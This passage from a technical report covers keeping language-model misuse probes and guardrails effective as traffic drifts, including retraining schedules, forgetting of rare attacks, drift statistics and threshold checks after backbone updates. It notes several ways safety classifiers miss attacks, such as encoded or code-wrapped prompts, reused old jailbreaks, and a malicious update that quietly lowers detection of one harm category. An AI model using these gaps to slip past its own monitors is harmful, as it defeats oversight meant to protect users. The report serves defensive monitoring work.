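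The first phase contained three types of attack: database commands inserted into web requests, malicious scripts inserted into web pages, and automated scans for weaknesses. The second phase contained three others: password guessing, attacks on faulty login systems, and exposure of sensitive data. The third phase contained all six. The researchers retrained the classifier either on the second phase alone or on the first two phases together. They measured F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged events that are attacks.

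| Test data | Trained on phase 1 | Retrained on phase 2 only | Retrained on phases 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: three old types | 0.905 | Not reported | 0.817 |
| Phase 2: three new types | 0.465 | 0.779 | 0.784 |
| Phase 3: all six types | 0.596 | 0.695 | 0.811 |

The original classifier's F1 fell from 0.905 on known attacks to 0.465 on new ones. Retraining on only the new attacks gave an F1 of 0.695 on the final phase, compared with 0.811 for retraining on both phases.

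The results don't include how well the classifier recognised the old attacks after training only on the new ones, which would measure forgetting directly. On the new attacks, the two retrained classifiers did almost equally well, with F1 scores of 0.779 and 0.784. When the test also included the old attacks, the classifier that had not retrained on them scored 0.116 lower than the other. Much of that gap probably comes from the old attacks, though false alarms on harmless events also affect F1.

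Adding the old data back did not fully protect performance on the old attacks. The combined classifier's F1 score on them was 0.817, down from 0.905. The researchers attribute the drop to a more varied training set, in which the old types carry less weight. F1 alone can't show whether the classifier missed more attacks or raised more false alarms.

The phases also differ too much for the gap between 0.811 and 0.905 to show an incomplete recovery. The 0.905 comes from a test with three types of attack, while the test that gave 0.811 had six. Sensitive data exposure, one of the three new types, made up 93% of the events in the second phase, so the classifier had few examples of the other two.

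Another approach is to train a detector on harmless traffic and have it flag anything else. *IDSForge* (2026) tests this on a week of network traffic in which Monday is entirely harmless. Trained on Monday alone, the detector reached an F1 of 98% on attacks from the whole week. Two detectors that learned from labelled attacks scored 79% and 63% after training through Tuesday, and caught up only after training on the full week.

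That result suggests that a detector may not need to see every attack family in advance. But *IDSForge* relies on a server's harmless traffic being largely known and stable. Users of a general chatbot keep finding new harmless uses for it, and a probe that flagged everything unfamiliar would block many of them.

### Forgetting in guardrails and malware classifiers

Guardrails that read a prompt's text can also miss a harmful request when its format is new. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's LlamaGuard-8B on 100 unsafe prompts and three altered versions of each. LlamaGuard caught 72% of the original prompts, 50% of the versions in a template, 20% of those hidden in program code and 12% of those in encoded text. The underlying requests were the same, so the change of format explains the lower detection rates.

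The researchers built their own classifier from GPT-2, a small language model, to adapt to such attacks. It identifies unfamiliar prompts and then trains on them. They tested it on ten jailbreak techniques, starting from the same classifier each time. After the updates, it caught nearly all the held-out examples of the new technique.

To test for forgetting, the researchers ran the updated classifiers on 954 ordinary prompts (640 unsafe and 314 safe). The median F1 was 0.85 when they trained only a small set of added weights and 0.80 when they trained the whole classifier. They interpret the higher score as minimal forgetting.

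But on this test set, a classifier that flagged every prompt would also score about 0.80:

F1 = 2 × 640 / (2 × 640 + 314) ≈ 0.80

The updates used only jailbreak prompts, with no harmless ones to keep the classifier from flagging too much. When the researchers trained the whole classifier, its F1 was between 0.800 and 0.801 for all ten techniques, as we would expect if it flagged nearly everything. Without a false-positive rate after the updates, we can't tell from the F1 score how well the classifier kept its original ability to separate safe from unsafe prompts.

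The researchers also updated a single classifier on all ten techniques in sequence. It caught 100% of the held-out attacks on average, or 98% if each round of training stopped once recall reached 95%. However, they describe testing the classifier on each technique after the update for that technique, so the scores show that it could learn each one in turn, but not whether it still recognised the first after learning the tenth.

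A forgetting test should also include the harmless data that a detector keeps receiving in use. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) argues that network detectors look more robust than they are when harmless traffic appears in only one round of training, because in practice it dominates every round. The same applies to misuse probes, since harmless traffic can itself make a probe lose rare attacks, as in the two-feature example.

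Forgetting matters in malware detection because an attacker can reuse an old program. Rahman, Coull and Wright (2022), in *On the Limitations of Continual Learning for Malware Classification*, found that methods designed to prevent forgetting in image classifiers worked poorly on malware. Methods that mix old examples into new training did better.

*MADAR* (Rahman, Coull and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker could exploit this forgetting by sending old malware to a detector that its developer had updated only with new samples. In the paper's simulation of monthly updates, the classifier forgot some harmless programs as well as malware families, so forgetting can raise the false-positive rate as well as lower recall. Attackers can reuse an old jailbreak just as easily, so a misuse probe faces the same risk even if the attack has disappeared from recent traffic.

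On Android apps, the researchers' method for choosing old examples came within 0.4 percentage points of the average accuracy of full retraining, using 50,000 training samples instead of 680,000. On the harder task of naming the malware family, it reached 85.8% with 20,000 samples, compared with 66.8% for the best earlier method.

The 0.4-point difference on Android apps may still hide a serious loss, because only about one app in ten in that dataset is malware. If every extra error were a missed malicious app, recall on malware would be about four percentage points lower, and recall on one small family could be much lower still. Rahman and colleagues report that precision, recall and F1 lead to the same conclusions, but overall recall can also hide the loss of a small family.

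### What carries over to a probe on a frozen backbone

When a developer retrains a probe but not its backbone, each prompt still produces the same activations, and only how the probe uses them changes. Fully retraining a text guardrail or a neural malware classifier also changes the features inside the network. Those features may then make an old attack harder to distinguish from a harmless input, even if the final classification step stays the same.

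The amount of forgetting in those detectors is therefore a poor guide to how much a linear probe would forget. It is somewhat more relevant to a probe with hidden layers, which can overwrite its own intermediate features during a warm start but can't change the backbone activations.

The web-attack classifier is closer to a linear probe in this respect, since it also learns from a fixed set of features. Its results support the concern that training only on new attacks can worsen performance on old ones. But the 0.116 difference in F1 is not an estimate of how much a probe would lose, because the classifier uses 28 features that describe events and the recent behaviour of one internet address, while a probe reads thousands of activations.

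The effect of missing examples carries over more directly to retraining a probe, because the Gemini and leave-one-dataset-out experiments used probes on unchanged language models. They also show that a probe can miss an attack even when the activations contain the information needed to detect it. An attention probe caught nearly all the long attacks after training on long prompts, and a linear probe caught nearly all of Mosscap after training on part of it. If a retrained probe misses a family of attacks that an earlier version caught on the same language model, the activations still contain the information the earlier version used.

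These experiments left out every example of the held-out group, which is realistic for an attack as rare as the encoded request on the hypothetical service. The results apply less well to an attack family that still contributes a few examples each week. The experiments also don't test whether a warm start would preserve the old probe's ability to catch an attack that is missing from the new training data, because the researchers fitted the probes separately for each training set.

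## Choosing how often to retrain

If a developer retrains too rarely, the probe becomes outdated as traffic changes, but each retraining could make it stop detecting a rare attack. The developer can retrain on a fixed schedule, such as once a month, or wait for an alarm, such as a rise in the measured error rate. They can also retrain after a known event, such as the publication of a new jailbreak, a change in the rules on what counts as harmful, or an update to the backbone.

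### The cost of waiting and the cost of retraining

Suppose that t weeks after training, a probe misses h × t more harmful requests a week than a fresh one would. If the developer retrains every T weeks, the extra misses average hT/2 a week. If each retraining costs C, in the same units, the average weekly cost is

C/T + hT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2C/h).

The hypothetical service receives 10,000 common harmful requests a week. Suppose recall on them falls by 0.14 percentage points a week, roughly the rate at which a fixed detector declined in *JailbreaksOverTime*. Then h is 14. If the developer values the labels, tests and staff time for one retraining as much as preventing 700 misses, the best interval is √(1,400/14) = 10 weeks.

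Suppose each retraining also has a 10% chance of losing an attack family without anyone noticing, and the developer considers such a loss as bad as 21,000 common misses. That adds 2,100 to C, and the best interval doubles to 20 weeks. If better training data and release tests cut the chance to 1%, the best interval drops to about 11 weeks, so a safer retraining process lets the developer retrain more often.

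This calculation assumes that a loss lasts until someone finds it, however often the developer retrains. Some losses end sooner, such as those caused by a few wrong labels in one week's sample. If 2% of retrainings cause a loss that the next retraining repairs, weekly retraining produces about one loss a year, lasting a week. Quarterly retraining produces about one every 12 years, lasting 13 weeks. The average exposure is about a week per year in both cases, so temporary losses are no reason to retrain less often. The next retraining doesn't repair a loss caused by missing examples, because the new sample usually lacks them too.

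### Deciding from a forecast

A fixed interval suits a probe that declines steadily. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, propose a rule that decides anew in each period. They define the total cost as

α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the deployed model's error rates in each period)

where α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. Their method looks at how earlier versions performed on later data and uses a simple regression to forecast the errors of current and future versions. It retrains when

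Q₉₅(cost if we retrain) < Q₉₅(cost if we keep the model)

Q₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the forecast total cost, so the rule compares bad outcomes instead of average ones.

This method had the lowest combined cost on six of seven datasets. On electricity price data, when retraining was expensive, its cost was 2.69, compared with 2.68 for a schedule chosen with perfect knowledge of the future. When retraining was cheap, it retrained too rarely, averaging 2.5 times compared with 5.6 for the perfect schedule. Alarms that respond only to changes in the data triggered the same number of retrainings whether retraining was expensive or cheap.

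A developer can't apply the rule to a misuse probe unchanged, because the average error rate barely rises when the probe stops detecting a rare attack. The developer has to either add the risk of this failure to α or give rare attack families more weight in the error.

*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) does count possible regressions as a cost. Its rule is to retrain when

P(shift) > churn cost / bias cost

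P(shift) is the probability that the data have changed. The churn cost covers computation, deployment risk and potential regressions, and the bias cost is the harm from errors that build up if the developer waits. With a churn cost of 2,800, as above, and a bias cost of 14,000, the developer should retrain once the probability exceeds 20%. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) uses the threshold churn / (churn + wait), which gives the same 20% if "wait" is the bias cost minus the churn cost, here 11,200.

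Known events fit this rule because they raise P(shift) before any errors appear in the data. They can also supply training examples immediately. In *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), fine-tuning a guard model on one example of each jailbreak strategy cut the success rate of those attacks by a factor of more than 15. The guard was a separate model, not a probe, but Tyagi and Heimersheim's results with a handful of positive examples suggest that a probe could also learn quickly.

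A change in the data does not by itself justify retraining. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) points out that a stale model does little harm if users rarely send the inputs it now gets wrong. If users start asking for more recipes and the probe already gives recipes very low scores, retraining would barely improve it.

### Schedules compared with alarms

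*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining on a schedule with retraining when an alarm goes off, using 3,933 simulated runs with a linear classifier. Each policy had the same maximum number of retrainings. One alarm responded to a high error rate and the other to a statistically significant change in the error rate. The table shows average accuracy on synthetic data after the data began to change, for a classifier that stayed fixed between retrainings.

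| Type of change | Fixed schedule | High-error alarm | Statistical alarm | No retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 70.3% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| Gradual | 71.2% | 61.4% | 55.2% | 50.1% |
| Recurring | 56.0% | 60.1% | 57.8% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule clearly performed best except when the data switched back and forth between two patterns, where it did worse, but not by a statistically significant amount. The high-error alarm triggered 66% to 77% of its retrainings in response to noise, before the data had changed. The statistical alarm often missed gradual change.

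Alarms may do even worse on misuse data, where positives are very rare. On card payment data with 3.5% fraud, the statistical alarm used up its retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 configurations. On the hypothetical service, only 0.1% of conversations are harmful. Dasari also assumed that correct labels arrive immediately, while a misuse probe's developer has to wait for a judge that makes mistakes.

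Work on malware is more favourable to retraining only when an alarm signals drift. *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models* (Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues, 2023) retrained three detectors over seven years of apps. Retraining only after an alarm meant seven or eight retrainings instead of 28 quarterly ones, and lowered performance by an average of 2.3%. However, the alarm monitored the detectors' accuracy, so it still needed labels every quarter and saved only the work of retraining.

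In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) instead used alarms that need no labels to decide when to retrain. They too came close to the accuracy of periodic retraining with fewer retrainings. But they tuned their classifiers on the test data, which they say gives an upper bound on performance.

The interval between retrainings also has to be at least as long as each one takes. In Dasari's simulation, a new retraining could not start while another was in progress. When each took 520 steps and one was scheduled every 500, about half of the planned retrainings never happened. Similarly, a developer who needs ten days to label data and test a new version can't release one every week.

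Dasari found that the choice of policy made no practical difference if the classifier also learned from every new labelled example. But if a misuse probe were updated continuously like this, the deployed version would never be quite the one that passed the release tests.

### Weekly and monthly retraining of a jailbreak detector

*JailbreaksOverTime* has the most relevant comparison of retraining intervals. Its dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from a website where users voted on 76 reusable templates. The researchers drew ten a day, favouring templates that were popular or gaining votes. They took the other 900 or so from online forums and the benign prompts from WildChat.

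The main detector was a language model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned to classify the text of a prompt, rather than a probe. The researchers trained it on the first month of data and then either left it alone or retrained it every week on all the data so far. They compared retraining on correct labels, which in practice would require human work, with retraining on labels the previous week's detector had assigned.

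Without retraining, the miss rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. The first row of the table gives recall over the whole period, and the other rows vary the retraining interval, the amount of initial data or the type of detector.

| Detector and initial data | Retraining interval | False-positive rate | Recall without retraining | Recall with correct labels | Recall with its own labels |
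|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, one month | Weekly | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Fine-tuned, one week | Weekly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| Fine-tuned, one week | Monthly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Fine-tuned, one week | Every two months | 0.3% | 95.5% | 99.6% | 95.5% |
| Frozen model with a trained classifier on top, one month | Weekly | 1% | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |

With correct labels, retraining every two months instead of every week lowered recall by only 0.2 points. Even when it retrained on its own labels, the detector that started from a month of data scored 99.7% in the final month with either weekly or monthly retraining, compared with 94.5% without retraining. The jailbreaks in this dataset changed slowly enough for occasional retraining to work.

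### When a detector labels its own training data

Retraining on the detector's own labels worked as well as retraining on correct ones only when the detector started with a full month of labelled data. When it started with one week, it did worse the longer it waited between retrainings. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall was 97.5% with weekly retraining and 96.3% with retraining every two months, both below the 98.0% of a detector that never retrained.

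The setup in the last row of the table is the closest to a misuse probe, because the language model stayed fixed and only the classifier on top learned. The classifier reached 99.9% when retrained with correct labels, but with its own labels it scored 0.8 points below the version that never retrained. That drop could be chance, since the researchers ran this experiment once and the fixed detector in their main experiment had an uncertainty of two points. The gap of more than four points between retraining with correct labels and with its own is less likely to be chance. The main result for self-labelling is therefore weak support for using it on a probe.

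*ADAPT* (2025), a study of malware detection, describes the danger as self-poisoning, in which the detector mislabels more examples as the data change and then trains on those wrong labels.

*JailbreaksOverTime* also tested retraining only on the examples the detector was least sure about, to save computation. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall fell from 99.8% with all the data to 97.8% with half or a quarter of it, and to 96.8% with a tenth. The detector labeled these examples itself, and its labels are most likely to be wrong where it is unsure. Molina-Coronado and colleagues also selected uncertain apps, but gave them correct labels. Average performance was 0.79 with labels for 45% of the apps, compared with 0.80 with labels for all of them. The drop for jailbreaks may therefore be due more to poor labels than to the smaller amount of data.

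### Why these results don't measure retention

The jailbreak researchers scored each version of the detector on the following week's prompts. This measures how well the detector adapts to current attacks, but it would not show that the detector had stopped catching an old attack if nobody used that attack that week.

The experiment also made old attacks easy to retain. The training data accumulated, so every version trained again on the earlier jailbreaks, a form of replay. Popular templates recurred because about half of the daily draws depended on total votes. The 76 templates appeared about 40 times each on average. Jailbreaks made up 17% of the dataset, whereas only 0.1% of conversations on the hypothetical service are harmful.

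A retention test would instead train each version only on recent weeks and score it on older templates that no longer appeared in those weeks. The paper reports no such test, but it does show that weekly recall is a poor guide to how well the detector catches attacks outside the data. The researchers tested the detector on two kinds of automatically generated attack that were missing from the dataset. Among the prompts that got a harmful response from a model, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

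### A sliding window or an accumulating dataset

How far back the training data goes matters more for retaining rare attacks than how often the developer retrains. Suppose a new jailbreak spreads on the hypothetical service in week 10, adds 50 examples to that week's sample, and then disappears. With a sliding window of 12 weeks, the versions from weeks 10 through 21 train on those examples. The week 22 version trains on none of them, and nothing unusual happens that week to warn the developer.

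If the dataset accumulates, the 50 examples stay, but their share of the positives shrinks from 2.4% in week 10 (50 of about 2,050) to 0.5% at the end of the year (50 of about 10,450). Fitting the probe to the rest may then reduce its recall on those 50, as Alboushy and colleagues suspected of their web-attack classifier.

Molina-Coronado and colleagues compared retraining windows, scoring each by the average of recall and the share of harmless apps left unflagged. Retraining on all data scored 0.80, on the latest 1,000 or 2,000 apps 0.79, and on the latest 100 only 0.70. In their data, 1,000 apps cover about nine months. The longer windows therefore scored almost as well as all the data, but the average doesn't show what happened to each malware family. They also describe malware that fades away and later resurfaces.

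Keeping every sample is practical for a simple probe. A year of samples contains 10.4 million conversations. Storing one list of 5,000 activations per conversation, at two bytes per activation, takes about 104 gigabytes. A probe that scores every token needs one list per token, so conversations of 1,000 tokens would take 1,000 times as much space.

Old labels can also become wrong. After a rule change like the one for Anthropic's biology classifier, examples labelled under the old rules would make a new version more likely to block work that is now allowed, so a developer who accumulates data has to relabel it. One compromise is to use a sliding window for benign traffic and keep harmful examples indefinitely.

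### When a faster schedule helps and when it adds risk

Retraining more often helps when new benign uses are causing false alarms, or when common attacks change within weeks and the traffic sample contains them. The labels have to be reliable, and the training data should still include the old attacks. Even then, the jailbreak results suggest little gain from retraining weekly instead of monthly, although attacks on a current service may change faster than attacks did in 2023.

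A faster schedule adds risk when the developer has too little time to test each version, or when the detector labels its own data. It also speeds up the gradual forgetting that comes with warm starts, which refitting from scratch avoids. In the earlier example with weight decay, the probe lost the encoded attack at the 21st retraining, which would come after about five months on a weekly schedule and more than five years on a quarterly one.

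A reasonable starting point is to retrain from scratch every month on accumulated data, and also after known events. Traffic alone won't supply enough examples of an attack as rare as the encoded request, however often the developer retrains. When testers learn of a new technique that rare, they should write examples of it immediately, and the developer should retrain on them without waiting for the next scheduled date.

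## Monitoring drift and deciding what should trigger retraining

Drift is a change over time in the traffic, the attacks or the activations a probe reads. Instead of relying only on a fixed retraining schedule, a developer can look for drift in the inputs and activations, the probe's scores, and its errors on conversations that a judge has labelled. A backbone update is another signal, and the developer usually knows its date in advance. Each signal calls for a different response, often something other than retraining.

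### Inputs and activations

To monitor inputs, the developer groups conversations by simple features, such as language, length, or whether they contain encoded text, and compares each group's share of recent traffic with its share of the training data. To monitor activations, the developer can compare their average on recent traffic with their average on the training data. Neither comparison needs labels, so both can reveal a new kind of use early.

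Banks monitor credit models like this because they may wait a year to learn which customers default. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out that such comparisons don't measure the effect on the model's predictions. Two changes can also cancel out if one raises the average predicted risk and the other lowers it.

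A change in activations affects a linear probe's score only to the extent that it lies along the probe's weights w. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, fine-tuned a model briefly on general instructions and, separately, on safety data. The average benign prompt moved about 29 standard deviations in activation space after the general training and 51 after the safety training. But along the probe's direction, it barely moved after the general training and moved about 2 standard deviations towards "harmful" after the safety training.

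Centred kernel alignment, a common measure of how similarly two models represent the same prompts, was no better as a guide. It was at least 0.993 out of a maximum of 1 in every layer compared between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, yet the probe's false-positive rate more than tripled.

A change in inputs or activations is a reason to investigate. The developer can have a judge label some of the new conversations and check whether the probe gets them wrong. If the conversations are harmless and the probe already gives them low scores, nothing needs to change.

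### The distribution of scores

Changes in the probe's scores are closer to what matters, since the scores decide which prompts it flags. Two statistics are in common use. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max over s of |F_old(s) − F_new(s)|

F(s) is the share of prompts that score s or less. The population stability index (PSI) divides the scores into bands and adds up the changes:

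PSI = Σ (p_j − q_j) × ln(p_j / q_j)

Here q_j is the old share of prompts in band j and p_j is the new share. Suppose the developer compares this week's benign conversations with those from the week the threshold was set.

| Score band | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 70% | 62% | 0.0097 |
| Low | 20% | 25% | 0.0112 |
| High, but below the threshold | 9.9% | 12.8% | 0.0075 |
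| At or above the threshold | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0007 |

The PSI is about 0.029. By the usual rule of thumb, which du Pisanie and colleagues trace to the credit industry, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, puts the upper threshold at 0.2. But the false-positive rate has doubled, adding 10,000 wrong flags a week. The doubling adds almost nothing to the PSI because so few prompts are in the top band.

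The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, is 0.08 when calculated at the band edges. That gap is at the top of the lowest band, among prompts the probe would never flag. At the threshold, the gap is only 0.001.

The significance test based on this statistic has the opposite problem to the PSI. With two samples of 200,000, it would raise an alarm over changes too small to matter, because any gap above about 0.0043 is significant at the 5% level. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among a bank's customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. With samples of 100,000, the test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of 0.15%.

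The PSI also becomes infinite if a band is empty in one of the samples. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 benign prompts has a 37% chance of containing none above the threshold.

One alternative in the review is to use the largest relative change in any band. In the table, that is 100% for the top band, compared with 29% for the next. The review warns that this measure is sensitive to changes in small groups, but here the small group is the one that matters. The sample still has to be large enough, and 200 wrong flags in the old week and 400 in the new one are enough.

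If the developer hasn't separated benign from harmful conversations, a rise in flags could also mean more attacks. About half of the hypothetical service's flags are correct, so doubling common misuse would raise the total number of flags about as much as doubling the false-positive rate. A judge has to label some of the flagged conversations before the developer changes anything.

Network intrusion detection systems have used changes in scores to trigger retraining automatically. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) describes a system that converts each connection's score into a probability that the connection is normal, then compares histograms of old and new probabilities. It uses a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the two samples together and splits them at random to measure how large a difference chance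 alone would produce. If the real difference is larger than chance can explain, the system selects a small set of old and new examples that accounts for the difference, labels the new ones itself, and trains on the set.

On data collected over several years, the method's F1 was up to 11.72% higher than that of an earlier system that also detects and adapts to shifts. The result is hard to apply to misuse probes. In one of the two tests, about 98% of the harmless connections in the newer data were synthetic, because the original data had too few. The method also looks for changes in normal behaviour, so it is better suited to finding new benign uses than to detecting when an old attack starts getting through.

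### Errors on judged conversations

The developer can have a judge label a random sample of traffic, then measure the probe's recall and false-positive rate directly to see whether a change in traffic has made the probe worse.

The hypothetical developer can measure false positives much more precisely than recall. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the weekly sample of 200,000 conversations contains about 200 wrong flags, give or take 14. If the rate rises to 0.25%, there will be about 500, which is obvious within a week. But the sample contains only about 200 harmful conversations. If recall falls from 97% to 95%, the probe flags 190 of them instead of 194, a difference that could be chance alone.

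Errors by the judge can distort the results far more. With the error rate in the earlier example, half of the conversations that the judge labels harmful are benign. The probe correctly leaves nearly all of those unflagged, so its measured recall is about 49% instead of 97%. If the developer switches judges, measured recall can jump even though the probe hasn't changed. The developer should keep a set of hand-labelled conversations and test the judge on them whenever the measured error changes.

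If the errors are real and the sample contains enough examples of them, retraining is the right response. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms sooner, but in the earlier example it also cut recall on the rare family from 66% to 54%.

### Why traffic doesn't reveal the loss of a rare attack

All these statistics can stay flat while the probe loses a rare attack family. Suppose its recall on the encoded request falls from 90% to 40%. That request arrives about once a week, so the number of flags falls by an average of one every two weeks, out of about 20,000 a week. The request makes up one conversation in 10 million, so even if its score changed completely, D would change by at most 0.0000001. The change would have to be more than 40,000 times as large to be statistically significant.

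*Concept Drift Detection from Multi-Class Imbalanced Data Streams* (2021) describes how changes that affect only rare classes go unnoticed because common classes dominate the statistics. It recommends monitoring each class separately. This works for a misuse category with dozens of examples a week, but not for the encoded request, which almost never appears in the sample.

The developer therefore needs to regularly score a small labelled set of old attacks, grouped by family. With 100 prompts per family, a fall from 90 flagged to 40 is unmistakable. Scoring all 2,000 prompts in the hypothetical red-team set takes almost no compute compared with serving 10 million conversations. The developer must keep these prompts out of training, as with the suite for testing new releases, because otherwise good results could mean only that the probe has learned those examples.

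The stored attacks will get the same results each time they are scored as long as the backbone, the probe, the threshold and the text around each prompt stay the same. Regular scoring is useful because one of these may change without the probe's developer knowing. For example, another team might quantize the model to save money or edit the system prompt. To catch such changes, the developer should send the stored attacks through the same system that serves users.

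Fixed prompts can't show whether the probe catches new variations on an old technique, so testers still need to add examples.

### What a backbone update does to the ranking

After a backbone update, the same prompts produce different activations. Duan tested 2,520 cases, which combined two models, four types of monitor, up to twelve updates, six layers and five versions of each probe, and found that fine-tuning damages probes far more often than quantization does. Before the main run, Duan defined a large drop as a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 and an operational failure as an AUC below 0.70 after the update.

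| Update | Large drop | Operational failure |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three kinds | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| The same, merged into the model | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| Fine-tuning on top of a quantized model (QLoRA) | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Merging the added weights into the model made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the fine-tuning and not from how the developer serves the fine-tuned model. Monitors for personal information had large drops in 57% of cases, the highest share of the four types. The cases are not fully independent, because the five versions of each probe were trained on overlapping data and all the results come from two models.

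Duan used facts available before testing, such as the type of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy, to partly predict which probes would fail. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, choosing them by predicted risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods did. This could help a developer with dozens of probes decide which to check first, but if there is only one probe, it is easier to test it.

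Bakker and Louizos (2026) repeated part of this work on two Qwen models in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. Quantization lowered AUC by at most 0.003 on the larger model and 0.036 on the smaller one. Fine-tuning the models on 256 or 512 examples to refuse harmful requests lowered AUC by 0.05 to 0.10. They trained these probes on XSTest, so the robustness of Duan's XSTest monitor doesn't extend to every fine-tune. This result also makes the choice of test data a weaker explanation for the small losses Tsatsos found.

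They also tested a probe that might need less repair. It uses the angles between a prompt's activations and those of a fixed set of reference prompts, rather than the activations themselves. When it combined six layers, fine-tuning lowered its AUC by at most 0.012 on the larger model and 0.042 on the smaller one. A version that used one layer at a time did worse than an ordinary probe on the larger model, with an average AUC loss of up to 0.13. These AUC results don't show whether the probe's threshold would still work.

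### What a backbone update does to the threshold

AUC depends only on how prompts rank against each other. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the AUC stays the same, but more prompts reach the threshold.

In the earlier example, benign scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 3.09. Adding 1 to every score raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1.8%. Subtracting 1 almost eliminates false positives, but recall falls from 66% to 28% on the rare family and from 97% to 82% on common attacks.

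Shire and Kim measured this effect in 18 cases drawn from 16 updates to public models. They trained linear probes, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and kept the probes and thresholds unchanged after the update. The first nine cases mostly compared a base model with the version its developer had trained to follow instructions. The other nine covered new releases of instruction-following models and individual steps of their training.

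The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine cases and two of the others. In the worst case, an update to Mistral-7B, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell by only 0.0058. Recall rose from 40% to 79% because harmful prompts also scored higher. On the hypothetical service, a rate of 15% would mean about 1.5 million wrong flags a week.

An update to Mistral's instruction-following model had the opposite effect, halving the probe's recall from 74% to 37%, although the AUC barely moved (0.978 to 0.973). False positives also became much rarer, so a developer who monitored only complaints about blocked requests might have thought the probe had improved.

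The two groups of cases also differed in prompt format, so the results don't show that updates to instruction-following models are safer. All the models were open and had at most 9 billion parameters.

The researchers' own fine-tunes suggest that the kind of training matters more than the amount. Training on safety data moved the false-positive rate much further from its target than training on general instructions did. The error was larger after 25 training steps than after 100 or 400, so a developer should run the check even when an update is small.

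### Checking the threshold without new labels

After an update, the developer can run stored benign prompts through the new model and count how many the probe flags. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, only about ten of 1,000 prompts are above the threshold, which makes the count noisy. Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all the stored scores instead. If T is the threshold and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, the estimated change in the false-positive rate is

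G = Q((T − μ_new)/σ_new) / Q((T − μ_old)/σ_old)

The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. For example, if the benign mean rises from 0 to 0.2 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.1, a threshold of 3.09 goes from 3.09 to 2.63 standard deviations above the mean. This makes the false-positive rate about 4.3 times as high as before.

Shire and Kim tested this and other checks on 156 combinations of model, dataset and layer from the first group. They counted a case as damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved.

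| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUC, by Duan's criteria | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Estimated rate | 0.918 | 0.898 |
| Direct count of flagged benign prompts | 0.936 | 0.886 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on benign scores | 0.966 | 0.543 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised so many false alarms because it responds to a change anywhere in the distribution. The estimated rate and the direct count did about equally well, and the count is simpler.

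A service with a false-positive rate of 0.1% needs far more stored prompts, because only about one in 1,000 would score above the threshold. Storing 100,000 would give about 100 above it. The estimated rate needs fewer prompts, but it assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, and small departures from that distribution matter more at such a high threshold.

None of the checks in the table tracks each kind of attack separately. Shire and Kim also simulated a malicious update that lowered detection of one category of harm. For one of the three categories they tried, recall fell by at least ten points in three of five runs without triggering either the AUC check or the estimated-rate check.

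A check on 47 to 99 stored harmful prompts per category did raise an alarm in all three runs. It gave no false alarms in 603 comparisons, but the researchers had set its alarm level to guarantee that. They also designed the check after seeing the results, so it may work less well on a new case. The result still supports keeping labelled attacks for each family, since the other two checks missed the loss completely.

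### Why the two studies judge staleness differently

Duan checks whether the old probe can still separate harmful from benign prompts, while Shire and Kim check whether its old threshold still gives the intended error rates. Duan also reports recall at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%, but not the false-positive rate at the old threshold. None of Shire and Kim's 18 cases is stale by Duan's criteria.

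A deployed probe must rank attacks above harmless prompts and have a suitable threshold. If the AUC is still good, you can fix a bad threshold by choosing a new one, but that won't help if the probe no longer ranks attacks above harmless prompts.

The two studies also found different changes in AUC, so the choice of measure doesn't fully explain why their results differ. The median change in AUC after LoRA fine-tuning was about -0.009 in Shire and Kim's runs and -0.037 in Duan's. The studies used different models, data and tasks. Duan's probes also used only the last token of a prompt, while Shire and Kim's averaged over tokens, and averaging may be more stable. Neither study tested which of these differences matters, so a developer can't assume that a particular update will damage only the threshold.

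### Resetting, realigning or retraining

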